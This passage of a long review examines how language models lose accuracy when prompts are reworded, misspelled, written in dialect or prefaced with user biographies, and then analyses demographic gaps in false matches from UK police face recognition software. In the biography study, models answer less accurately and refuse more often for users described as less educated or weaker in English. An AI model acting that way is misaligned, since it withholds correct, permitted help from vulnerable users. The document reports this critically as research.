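|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | −83.9 | −9.0 | −3.6 | −12.5 |
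| Mixtral 8x22B | −78.6 | −21.4 | −17.9 | −21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −75.0 | −14.3 | −10.7 | −12.5 |
| GPT-4o | −62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −51.7 | −5.4 | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| o1-preview | −3.6 | −1.8 | −3.6 | −1.8 |
| Average | −55.9 | −8.5 | −7.0 | −12.9 |

The first column contains the largest losses, but it is better evidence about very long inputs than about small changes such as irrelevant details. The documents filled most of the context window, and the prompt falsely introduced them as context that the model might find useful. Many of the failures were also not mistakes in reasoning, since models gave no proper answer to about 30% of these prompts, often because they fell into endless repetition. Llama 3.1 8B never gave a proper answer.

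The smaller losses are hard to interpret. Each experiment used only 56 questions, so each question is worth 1.8 points, and the researchers drew a new random sample for each experiment. If a model gets 90% of such questions right, its scores on two samples will often differ by 6 points by chance alone. GPT-4o's results with odd instructions and background details are consistent with no effect, while Mixtral's losses of about 20 points are probably real.

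The odd instruction also gives the model a second task. The numerical answer stays the same, but some loss of accuracy might result from doing what the user asked. The background details are closer to an incidental change. However, each tested model wrote its own additions to the questions, so different models answered different questions, and a careless addition could have changed the problem.

Chatziveroglou and colleagues found that accuracy losses did not grow steadily with problem difficulty, which they measured by the number of sentences in the standard solution. They had expected larger losses on harder problems, because a longer chain of steps offers more places to go wrong, but the average loss varied by only about 5 to 10 points between easy and hard problems. The hardest levels contained very few questions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate trend. Larger models did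 not reliably lose less accuracy. Mixtral 8x22B had the largest average loss, even though several of the other models were a fraction of its size.

### Misspelled and reworded medical questions

Typos are the most common accidental change to a prompt, and in most cases they clearly don't change the correct answer. On general benchmarks, they now reduce the strongest models' accuracy only slightly. In Brittlebench, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 lost little accuracy on MMLU. Researchers have studied medical prompts separately because errors in medicine can do more harm.

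*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) summarises several studies, including RAmBLA (2024), in which Bolton and colleagues misspelled words in biomedical questions. The models they tested were robust to the errors. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure that combines missed and false answers, stayed at 0.84 even with three altered characters. Distracting sentences did more harm, cutting performance by 20% for Llama 2 7B and 38% for Mistral, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. Similarly, in arithmetic problems, a plausible but irrelevant statement caused far larger losses than a change of name.

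Alkaeed's own experiment tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models specialised for medicine on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a benchmark of medical examination questions. A program replaced medical terms with synonyms in one version of each question and reordered the sentences in another. According to the abstract, minor variations in phrasing can alter clinical advice, and models often "break down" when sentences are reordered.

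The results are much milder than this. The main table reports how similar the models' responses were to the reference answers, and how often the models gave valid responses and followed the formatting instructions. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with synonyms and to 94.2% with reordered sentences. The other models declined by similar amounts. Alkaeed's conclusion describes a fall in "accuracy" from 98–99% to 94–95%, but those figures match the valid-response rates, and the paper notes that a valid response may still be clinically wrong. In one striking example, a model changes its diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary oedema after a rewording, but a single example cannot show how often this happens.

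The rewording may also have changed some questions. Alkaeed gives "stethoscope", an instrument, as a replacement for "auscultation", which means listening to the body. The program chose synonyms by how similar their numerical representations were, and related words can score highly without meaning the same thing. A changed negation or disease stage could change the right answer to a medical question, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such measures can miss either one.

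### Messages from patients

Patients' messages can be anxious, untidy or vague, unlike exam questions written by professionals. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patient messages in nine ways meant to leave the clinical facts unchanged. Some changes imitated typing and software errors, such as typos and extra white space. Others made the tone uncertain or dramatic, and others swapped or removed signs of the patient's gender. The researchers then used four models, including GPT-4, to decide whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit or receive a resource such as a lab test.

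The altered messages made the models about 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage at home. Random errors would send some patients to a doctor unnecessarily and keep others away, but these errors mostly reduced care. Dramatic language and slang had the largest effect.

A change in the model's advice is stronger evidence of error for some of the nine alterations than for others. Extra white space has no bearing on a patient's illness, so advice that changes with it is inconsistent. An uncertain tone can be informative, because a patient who "thinks" she may have had a fever has given weaker evidence of one than a patient who reports it as a fact. A doctor might reasonably ask her more questions. Gender can also be informative, as with abdominal pain. Since a change in advice may be justified in these cases, researchers need to compare the advice with a clinician's judgement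 of the case.

Gourabathina and colleagues compared the models' advice with clinicians' answers. The models made about 7% more errors for female patients and more often told them to manage at home, even when the researchers had removed explicit signs of gender. The models may have inferred gender from the remaining text, but the difference could also arise because male and female patients write about different complaints, some of which are harder to assess. Comparing two versions of the same message isolates the effect of gender more cleanly.

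### Dialect, English proficiency and education

In *One Language, Many Gaps*, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested language models on more than 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each in its original wording and in African American Vernacular English. They hired speakers of the dialect, including some with a background in computer science, to rewrite the problems for this benchmark, called ReDial. Almost all the models, from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, did significantly worse on the dialect versions than on the originals.

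The specification for a program that sorts a list is the same in either dialect, so the model has no good reason to answer differently. The change in ReDial is therefore more clearly incidental than those in most of the medical studies. Because dialect speakers wrote the versions, ReDial also avoids the stereotyped dialect that an automatic converter might produce. A rewritten problem can still differ from the original in length or clarity, so some of the loss may come from the rewriting rather than the dialect. A third version, reworded in standard English, would help to separate these effects.

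In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of an invented user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B tended to answer less accurately when the biography described a user with less education or weaker English, and the losses were largest when it described both.

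Part of the effect came from refusals. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated user who was not a native speaker, compared with 3.6% when the prompt contained no biography. The correct option in a multiple-choice question does not depend on who is asking, and neither a wrong choice nor a refusal helps the user. A sensible use of the biography would be to explain the answer more simply to someone with little schooling, as a teacher might.

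These percentages can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots, because all three models date from 2024 or earlier and few people give a biography before asking a science question. But a model can also get such details from other sources, such as a profile that a chatbot keeps from earlier conversations. A user's dialect or level of English also shows in almost every message they write, so even a small loss of accuracy repeatedly affects the same people.

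## Why do language models react to such changes?

A language model processes a prompt's layout together with its words, so almost any change to the prompt slightly shifts the probability of the next token. Researchers have proposed four causes within the models to explain why a small shift sometimes changes the answer: small margins between competing answers, biases towards certain labels or positions, altered tokenisation, and formats that were rare in the training data. Others argue that in many of the reported cases the model still answered correctly, but the scoring program failed to recognise the answer.

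### Small margins and biased formats

Take a question with two options, A and B. The *margin* is the log probability of the right option minus that of the wrong one, so the model chooses correctly when the margin is positive. Suppose that over many questions the margin has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. A new prompt format then adds a bias b towards option A on every question. This raises the margin by b when A is right and lowers it by b when B is right. If each option is right half the time,

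accuracy = ½ [Φ(m + b) + Φ(m − b)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The table shows the effect of a bias of 2 on a model with small margins and on one with large margins.

| Mean margin | Accuracy with no bias | Accuracy with b = 2 | Loss in points | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 69.1% | 53.0% | 16.1 | 1.5 |
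| m = 3 | 99.9% | 92.1% | 7.8 | 59 |

With the small margins and the biased format, the model correctly answers 99.4% of the questions whose answer is A and 6.7% of those whose answer is B. The bias is now larger than the margin on most of the B questions, though the questions are no harder than before. A stronger model tends to have larger margins, so it loses fewer points to the same format. Its number of errors can still grow several-fold, because it made few to begin with.

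The example does not explain where the bias comes from, and it applies the same bias to every question. With evenly balanced answers, accuracy cannot fall below 50%, however large b becomes. If A is right in a share q of the questions, a very large bias towards A brings accuracy to q. LLaMA-2-13B's 4.3% accuracy with colons therefore requires either a favoured answer that was seldom right or a bias that varied between questions. A format could also reduce m by making the question harder to interpret, and the formula does not cover long written answers.

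The evidence for small margins is mostly indirect. If they matter, a model's answers should vary most between prompts on difficult items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested this on texts that both models and people had classified. A model's answers generally varied more between prompts on texts that the human coders disagreed on, but the strength and even the direction of this relationship differed between models.

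Researchers can test for bias more directly by replacing the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A". No label is right for such an input, so if the model favours one, the bias must come from the rest of the prompt or from training. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), summarises this method, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2021. They identified three biases: towards the label that appears most often in the solved examples, towards the label nearest the end of the prompt, and towards tokens that are common in training text. Reordering the examples or renaming the options from A and B to I and II can therefore change an answer.

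### Altered tokens and unfamiliar formats

A small change in spelling or spacing can alter how the software splits the text into tokens. A typo, for example, can turn one familiar token into several fragments that rarely occur together. The split also depends on the model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that Llama-2-7B divides "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole.

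*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measures how far such changes move a model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. On open-ended instructions, typos moved it furthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms, though a large movement does not necessarily change the model's answer. Liu and Chu attribute this order to tokenisation, since typos break up tokens while a paraphrase leaves most of them intact. But a typo also makes a word harder to identify, and their experiment does not separate the two effects. Feeding a model the same text split into tokens in two different ways would separate them.

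Unfamiliar formats are the fourth proposed cause. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that developers train language models on language rather than ideas, so the same idea in a different form may get a different response. This suggests that common formats should work better than rare ones, but the evidence is mixed. *The language of prompting* (2023) compared prompts that differed in word frequency, ambiguity, length and perplexity (how improbable a text is according to a model) and found that these properties affected models "in unexpected ways". In Su and colleagues' separator experiment, three of the five models did better with an exclamation mark than with the more common line break.

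Training experiments test the idea better because the researcher controls which formats the model sees. Sadrieh trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B, on the same tasks with between one and about six prompt templates per dataset. Training on more templates generally raised both the average score and the score with the worst template, and made answers to individual questions more stable. The advantage over training on one template was larger on templates the models had seen than on new ones. The new templates also came with new tasks, so familiarity with the format may explain only part of that difference. Still, the results suggest that training on varied formats helps, at least in small models.

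### What happens inside the models

Liu and Chu also tried to explain why equivalent prompts get different probabilities at all. They treat the part of the network after a given layer as a smooth function of that layer's hidden state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning. A first-order approximation then gives

|change in log P(right token)| ≲ ‖∇ log P(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

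The first factor is the steepness of the log probability at h₀, and the second is the distance between the two hidden states. If the product is close to zero, the two prompts must give almost the same probability. A large product allows the probabilities to differ but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Liu and Chu computed this bound for 11 models, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two hidden states grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 70 in the last. The steepness declined, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. For comparison, they trained ResNet, an image classifier, and found that it drew images of the same class together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models do not cluster equivalent prompts in this way. Within each series of models, those with a higher bound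 also scored worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to match at one layer, sensitivity fell.

These results show that the differences pass through the hidden states, but the explanation has weaknesses. An upper bound only limits how much the probability can change, and the actual change may be smaller. The approximation is reliable only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with ResNet is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, but a distance of 70 means the language model's vectors were not scaled this way. Unscaled vectors often grow longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distance even if their directions stayed equally close. None of the 11 models has more than 4 billion parameters, and some are versions of GPT-2, from 2019.

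Qin and colleagues studied larger models and a different quantity. They mask the words of a question in every possible combination and record v, the log odds of the right answer, for each masked version. From these values they compute *interactions*, the contributions that words make jointly. For the two words in "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the formula is

I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither).

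Larger sets of words follow the same pattern of additions and subtractions. In one of their examples, the model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. When they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template, the model switched from the right answer, dogs, to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so this combination no longer supported the right answer.

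They repeated this for 50 open models with templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. When the answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7% stayed similar in both sign and size. In several cases they examined individually, most strong interactions were unstable even though the answer stayed the same. This fits the margin example. Changing the format often changes the model's internal calculation, but the answer changes only if the net shift exceeds the margin.

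Their sensitivity score divides the change in each interaction by its average size under the two templates. A reversed sign always gives 2, the maximum. The models' average scores ran from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so even the steadiest model changed a great deal internally. Four factors went with lower scores:

- further training on instructions or dialogues;
- more parameters within the same series;
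- a dense design, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, instead of a mixture of experts, which uses only some parts of the network for each token;
- solved examples in the prompt, with most of the benefit coming from the first.

All four mainly steadied interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words, the least stable kind, hardly improved.

Each extra word doubles the number of masked versions the method needs, so the question about eggs, with nine words and four one-word options, needs 8,192. Masked questions are also unlike anything a user would send. The interactions always add up to the model's output, but the way they are calculated guarantees this for any function. Qin and colleagues give better evidence for the method by showing that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce the output. Their analysis traces the instability to particular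 combinations of words, but it does not explain why capital letters in the template disturb those combinations.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that a change of format mostly does not confuse language models. In their view, much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring rules that miss correct answers, because the rules compare the probabilities of the answer options or look for an answer in one exact form. Such confusion would be surprising, since developers train models on instructions in many formats.

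Hua and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and the commercial models GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the prompts into 12 templates with different instructions, option labels and ways of asking for an answer. They then scored the responses in two ways. One method used conventional rules, such as ranking the options by probability. The other gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and had it judge whether the two answers meant the same.

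The scoring method made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ran from 25% to 90% across templates when they ranked options by probability, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so one figure must be wrong.)

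Model rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order. The last column shows the share of questions that one model got right with some templates and wrong with others. These figures come from a separate check, in which people marked the model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

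| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional rules | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with mixed results, marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 34% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 12% |

The MATH result supports their case particularly well. MATH's conventional scoring program uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the language-model judge's. So a well-designed scoring rule can remove the problem without a language model as judge.

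One objection is that the judge could also be sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same judging tasks under five wordings of the instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Repeating one prompt with almost no randomness gave 0.89, while changing the wording gave an average of 0.40 according to the main results table, although the text mentions 0.24. For judging whether an answer is correct, the average was 0.47, ranging from 0.20 to 0.85 across models. Randomness alone could reduce agreement by a similar amount, since repeating an identical prompt at a more typical randomness setting gave 0.39.

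This is a good reason to distrust judges in general, but it does little to weaken the argument in *Flaw or Artifact?* Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instructions essentially the same for every template, and the judge only had to compare a response with a known answer. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced almost identical accuracies on ARC-Challenge, and the human marks agreed closely with the judge's.

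Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but their human marks give reason to doubt this. Over all six benchmarks, 27% of the questions had mixed results, though the paper emphasises the other 73%. Average accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with each of two formats but fails a different 20 each time, its results differ on 40 questions. For someone who asks a single question, those changes matter more than the average. The results on the three multiple-choice benchmarks also fit the small-margin explanation. People marked Gemma 2's answers on all three, and mixed results were most common on GPQA, which has the hardest questions.

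Sadrieh found the same pattern with a different method. On average across four models and 11 datasets, 54% of the variation within individual questions arose because different templates suited different questions, rather than because some templates were better overall.

The scoring method can explain part of the most striking result by Sclar and colleagues. LLaMA-2-13B did far better with colons when they checked its written output instead of ranking the options. That check was also strict, so nobody knows how a human marker would have scored the same answers. Scoring cannot explain outputs that are wrong under any reasonable rule, such as Claude Sonnet 5's refusals on long documents or code that does not run.

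Researchers also disagree about which conventional scoring rule produces the variation. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared ranking by probability with exact matching of written answers for eight open models on 52 tasks. Ranking gave steadier scores for every model. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points with ranking and 16 with written answers. Hua and colleagues, in *Flaw or Artifact?*, had found wide variation with ranking for the same model. The prompts may account for the difference. Seleznyov and colleagues included two solved examples in the same format as the question, which show the model how an answer should begin. Hua and colleagues used templates that also varied how the prompt asked for the answer.

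A model that is steady when ranking answers may not be steady in everyday use. Sadrieh points out that ranking gives the model a list of possible answers, and the right one only has to stay slightly ahead of the others. A deployed chatbot has to produce the answer itself. For long mathematical solutions, Seleznyov and colleagues report in a poster that the steadier method of generating text depends on the model, and that one method can be twice as sensitive as another.

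### Do people react to reworded instructions too?

People's answers to surveys also depend on wording, so some sensitivity to wording might be natural in a model trained on human text. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked people and five open models to do two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion it describes. People and models got the same prompts, a basic one and nine variations for each task. Ten people judged each text under each prompt, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Each model gave 100 answers per text and prompt.

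The researchers measured how far each variation moved the distribution of answers, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Most of the figure for people is probably sampling noise, because their distributions were based on ten answers rather than 100, and changing only a conjunction produced a divergence of 0.31 for people on the offensiveness task. The models' figures depended far more on the variation, with a standard deviation of 0.14 compared with 0.03 for people.

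Significance tests give a clearer result because they account for the small samples. People's answers changed significantly with five of the nine variations for offensiveness and three of the nine for emotion. Replacing the labels had the largest effects on people and also strongly affected the models. This is reasonable, since different labels make it a somewhat different question. Capital letters in the labels had no significant effect on people in either task. On the offensiveness task, however, they moved the models' answers by 0.11 to 0.45, compared with 0.03 to 0.10 for the conjunction.

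Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models, but in their tests people's answers still changed significantly when labels were reversed in the offensiveness task and when one label was misspelled in the emotion task. Both tasks are matters of opinion, so the study measures changes in answers rather than losses in accuracy.

Subasic and colleagues ran a similar comparison for judging. Their ten human annotators rated 650 items under the same reworded instructions and reached a kappa of 0.80, twice the models' average. The true gap may be smaller, since the researchers rescaled the human figures, and a related measure that is usually close to kappa was only 0.63. Both studies still suggest that people notice when a rewording changes the task, and that changes that don't alter it mostly affect people less than models.

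### Which remedies work?

If a format biases a model towards one label, a developer can estimate the bias and subtract it. A method called Batch Calibration does this without using the correct answers. It averages each label's log probability over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from the label's log probability on each question. In the two-option example, the average lean towards A equals b when each option is correct half the time. Subtracting it raises accuracy from 53.0% back to 69.1%.

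Seleznyov and colleagues tested calibration on their eight open models, all with at most 9 billion parameters. Calibration significantly narrowed the spread between formats in six models, raised average accuracy in all eight, and required almost no extra computation. This is good evidence that label bias is a cause of the spread, because removing the bias would not help otherwise. Some spread remained, so bias is not the only cause.

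Calibration can reduce accuracy when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose that A is right 90% of the time, m is 3 and the format has no bias. The average lean towards A is then 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4, because A is usually right. Calibration subtracts this as if it were a bias, and accuracy falls from 99.9% to 75.3%. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label account for 90% of each task, calibration's performance fell more than that of the other methods, and it ranked below ordinary prompting. Calibration also requires a fixed set of labels and access to their probabilities.

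A developer without that access can send the same question in several formats and take the most common answer. On ten tasks, this majority vote cut GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8, with accuracy practically unchanged. The average spreads were already small, but some tasks had spreads of 8 to 10 points. Voting narrowed the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. Each additional format requires another run of the model.

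Averaging the probabilities from several formats worked less well. It significantly narrowed the spread in four of the eight open models but lowered accuracy, because one very poor format could distort the average. A vote is less vulnerable to this, as the two-option example shows. Suppose that three formats have biases of 0, 0 and 6 towards A but otherwise give the same margins. Averaging the margins leaves a bias of 2, and with m = 0.5 accuracy is 53.0%. In a vote, the two unbiased formats always agree and so decide the answer, and accuracy is 69.1%. Voting would not prevent the distortion if most of the formats were biased the same way.

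Subasic and colleagues report that, for language models used as judges, combining several wordings of a prompt only where needed gives 86% of the stability of always using five. This costs about twice as much as using a single prompt, while always using five wordings costs five times as much.

Training could in principle remove the sensitivity, so that users would not need repeated runs. The simplest approach is to fine-tune a model on many formats. Seleznyov and colleagues did this with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread across formats narrowed significantly in only one of the eight models and widened in another.

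Sadrieh investigated why training on several phrasings might fail. During training, each phrasing produces a *gradient*, a list of how much to raise or lower each parameter. For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings of the same example produced gradients in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients, as standard training does, reduced their size by about a fifth. Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES instead discards the smallest entries, finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the entries that agree with it. A related method, Prompt-DARE, discards entries at random.

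On Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B, both methods roughly halved the variance of scores between phrasings of the same question, though Llama lost some accuracy. The methods did not reliably improve the score with the worst template, and greater consistency did not always mean more correct answers. In a sample of six unstable questions, the model trained with Prompt-TIES answered four the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

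The benefit also disappeared in the two larger models, which have 8 billion parameters and which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. Sadrieh suspects LoRA was responsible, but the experiment didn't test its effect separately from that of model size. Simply shuffling all the phrasings into the training data gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models.

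## Why does one face-match threshold give some groups far more false matches?

A language model's answer changes when a shift in its probabilities exceeds the margin between two options. Similarly, a face recognition system's decision changes when a similarity score crosses the match threshold. Nearly all pairs of different people score far below this threshold. False matches come only from the few unusually similar pairs at the top of the range, called the *upper tail* of the distribution. If all the scores in one group are slightly higher, several times as many of its pairs can score above the threshold.

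### How a small shift multiplies false matches

Suppose that the scores between different people in group A have a normal distribution, and that the operator sets the threshold 4 standard deviations above the mean. The false match rate is the share of the distribution above that point:

FMR = 1 − Φ(4) ≈ 0.003%.

In group B the scores have the same spread, but the mean is 1 standard deviation higher. The same threshold is therefore only 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the false match rate is 1 − Φ(3) ≈ 0.135%, about 43 times as high. Yet the two groups' scores look much alike, since their distributions overlap by about 62%.

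A search makes many such comparisons. The table shows the FPIR, calculated with NIST's formula, for databases of three sizes. Each database contains only faces from the same group as the person searched for.

| Faces in the database | FPIR, group A | FPIR, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 74% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 27% | almost 100% | 3.7 |

The ratio falls as the database grows because no rate can exceed 100%. A stricter threshold raises the ratio. With the threshold 5 standard deviations above group A's mean, both groups have far fewer false matches, but group B's false match rate is 110 times group A's. A ratio between two groups therefore means little without the threshold and the size of the database.

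The formula assumes that the comparisons within a search are independent, but in practice they are not, because some people resemble many more people than others do. Suppose that half of group B never produce a false match and the other half have a false match rate of 0.27%. The average is still 0.135%, but with 1,000 faces the FPIR is 47% instead of 74%, because the false matches are concentrated in fewer searches.

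*Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) found such shifts in real scores when comparing African-American and Caucasian faces. In every algorithm tested, pairs of different African-Americans tended to score higher than pairs of different Caucasians, which means more false matches at a given threshold. Pairs of images of the same African-American person also scored higher, which means fewer missed matches. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) found that women had more errors of both kinds than men. Pairs of different women scored higher than pairs of different men in all three ethnic groups studied, while images of the same woman scored lower than images of the same man.

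A group can have many false matches even if the software tells its members apart well. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) measured how far apart the two sets of scores lie with

d′ = |μ_G − μ_I| / √((σ_G² + σ_I²)/2),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, G stands for pairs of the same person and I for pairs of different people. African-American men had the highest d′, so they would have the fewest missed matches if each group had its own threshold, set to give the same false match rate. With one threshold for everyone, Caucasian men had the lowest false match rate and African-American women the highest.

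Correcting this with a separate threshold for each group would require an operator to know or guess an unknown person's group before searching, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. Separate thresholds also make a system look better in tests than it will be in use. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) calls such results "overly optimistic" about fairness. It adds that the ISO/IEC standard on demographic differences recommends a single global threshold, with error rates reported for each group.

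### The test of the police database software

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the police database software Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5 with photographs of 401 volunteers from actors' agencies and the police cadets. The reference database held about 180,000 custody images, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches. Some of the probe images were selfies or outdoor snapshots, but all were in focus and showed the whole face, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Many images from security cameras are much poorer.

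The table gives the results for all volunteers, for the 60 Black women and for the 86 White men. For the TPIR here, a search is successful if the right person is among the top two candidates.

| Threshold | TPIR, all | TPIR, Black women | TPIR, White men | FPIR, all | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
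| 0.80 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software correctly identified Black women and White men about equally often when they were in the database. When they were not, it returned a false match in about one in ten searches for Black women and in none for White men. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the true positive identification rate (TPIR) for Black women by only 1.4 percentage points but multiplied their false positive identification rate (FPIR) by eight. Their FPIR at 0.85 was close to that of White men at 0.75.

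At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 4.0% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for White subjects. The differences between White subjects and the other two groups are statistically significant, but the difference between Asian and Black subjects is not.

The figure for Black subjects averages very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). Among Asian subjects, men had the higher rate (5.3% against 3.0%), though this could be chance. The overall difference between women (3.8%) and men (1.5%) therefore comes mainly from Black women. Age also mattered, with an FPIR of 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. A quarter of the custody images are spread across ages from about 40 to 76, so an older person has fewer images of people the same age to be confused with.

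If scores followed a normal distribution, a small shift could produce such gaps. If every comparison also had the same chance of a false match, an FPIR of 0.04% against 180,000 images would put the threshold about 5.9 standard deviations above the mean, and an FPIR of 5.5% would put it about 5.0 above. A shift of roughly 0.9 standard deviations would then account for a nearly 140-fold difference in FPIR. This is only an illustration, because the tails of real scores may not be normal and the comparisons are not independent. About 116,000 people supplied the 180,000 images, so the same lookalike can appear several times.

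A threshold of 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but the software then missed some groups more often than others. It found 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of White and 86.9% of Black subjects who were in the database, and all three differences are statistically significant. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83.0%. Missed matches harm different people from false matches, since a missed match can leave a victim's case unsolved or let a suspect escape notice.

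These results apply to an old version of the software. Cognitec's current version is 5.9, and the company told Biometric Update that later versions have greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

### From 180,000 images to 19 million

The Police National Database holds about 19 million searchable custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, and police run around 25,000 searches a month. The database has over 100 times as many images as the test used. If false matches increased with database size as they do under NIST's formula, the overall FPIR would rise from 2.7% to about 94% at a threshold of 0.80, and from 0.2% to about 19% at 0.85.

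Even finding no false matches at 0.90 does not guarantee that police searches at that threshold would produce none. If an error has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical researchers, recommends the rule for trials in which no patient suffered a side effect. With no false positives in 3,914 searches, the true FPIR could still be as high as 0.08%. By NIST's formula, that rate would rise to about 8% with 19 million images. The limit should be higher because the searches were all of the same 401 people and so were not independent.

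These projections are crude, and the one for 0.80 is probably too high. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the share of searches with potential matches fell from 56% to 14% under a higher threshold, which police soon abandoned. Real probe images are often lower quality than the test images, which can lower their scores. The FPIR of Cognitec's software may also grow more slowly than the formula predicts, as it does for some other software.

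The make-up of the database matters as well as its size, because most false matches are between people of the same group. Howard and colleagues are therefore concerned about fairness when police search databases of demographically similar people. The NPL's test database had equal numbers of images from each of six groups. In the arrest figures the NPL cites, White men account for 69% of arrests in these groups and Black women for 1%. If the 19 million images had the same proportions, about 13 million would show White men, over 400 times as many as in the test. Only about 190,000 would show Black women, roughly six times as many as in the test. The FPIR for White men would therefore be far higher than in the test, and the gap between the groups could narrow.

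### Who appears among the wrong candidates?

When police search a face database after a crime, a false match may make a suspect of the person whose photo the software returns, but it does not harm the unknown person in the probe image. The number of innocent people affected in each group therefore depends on both the algorithm and whose images the police search for.

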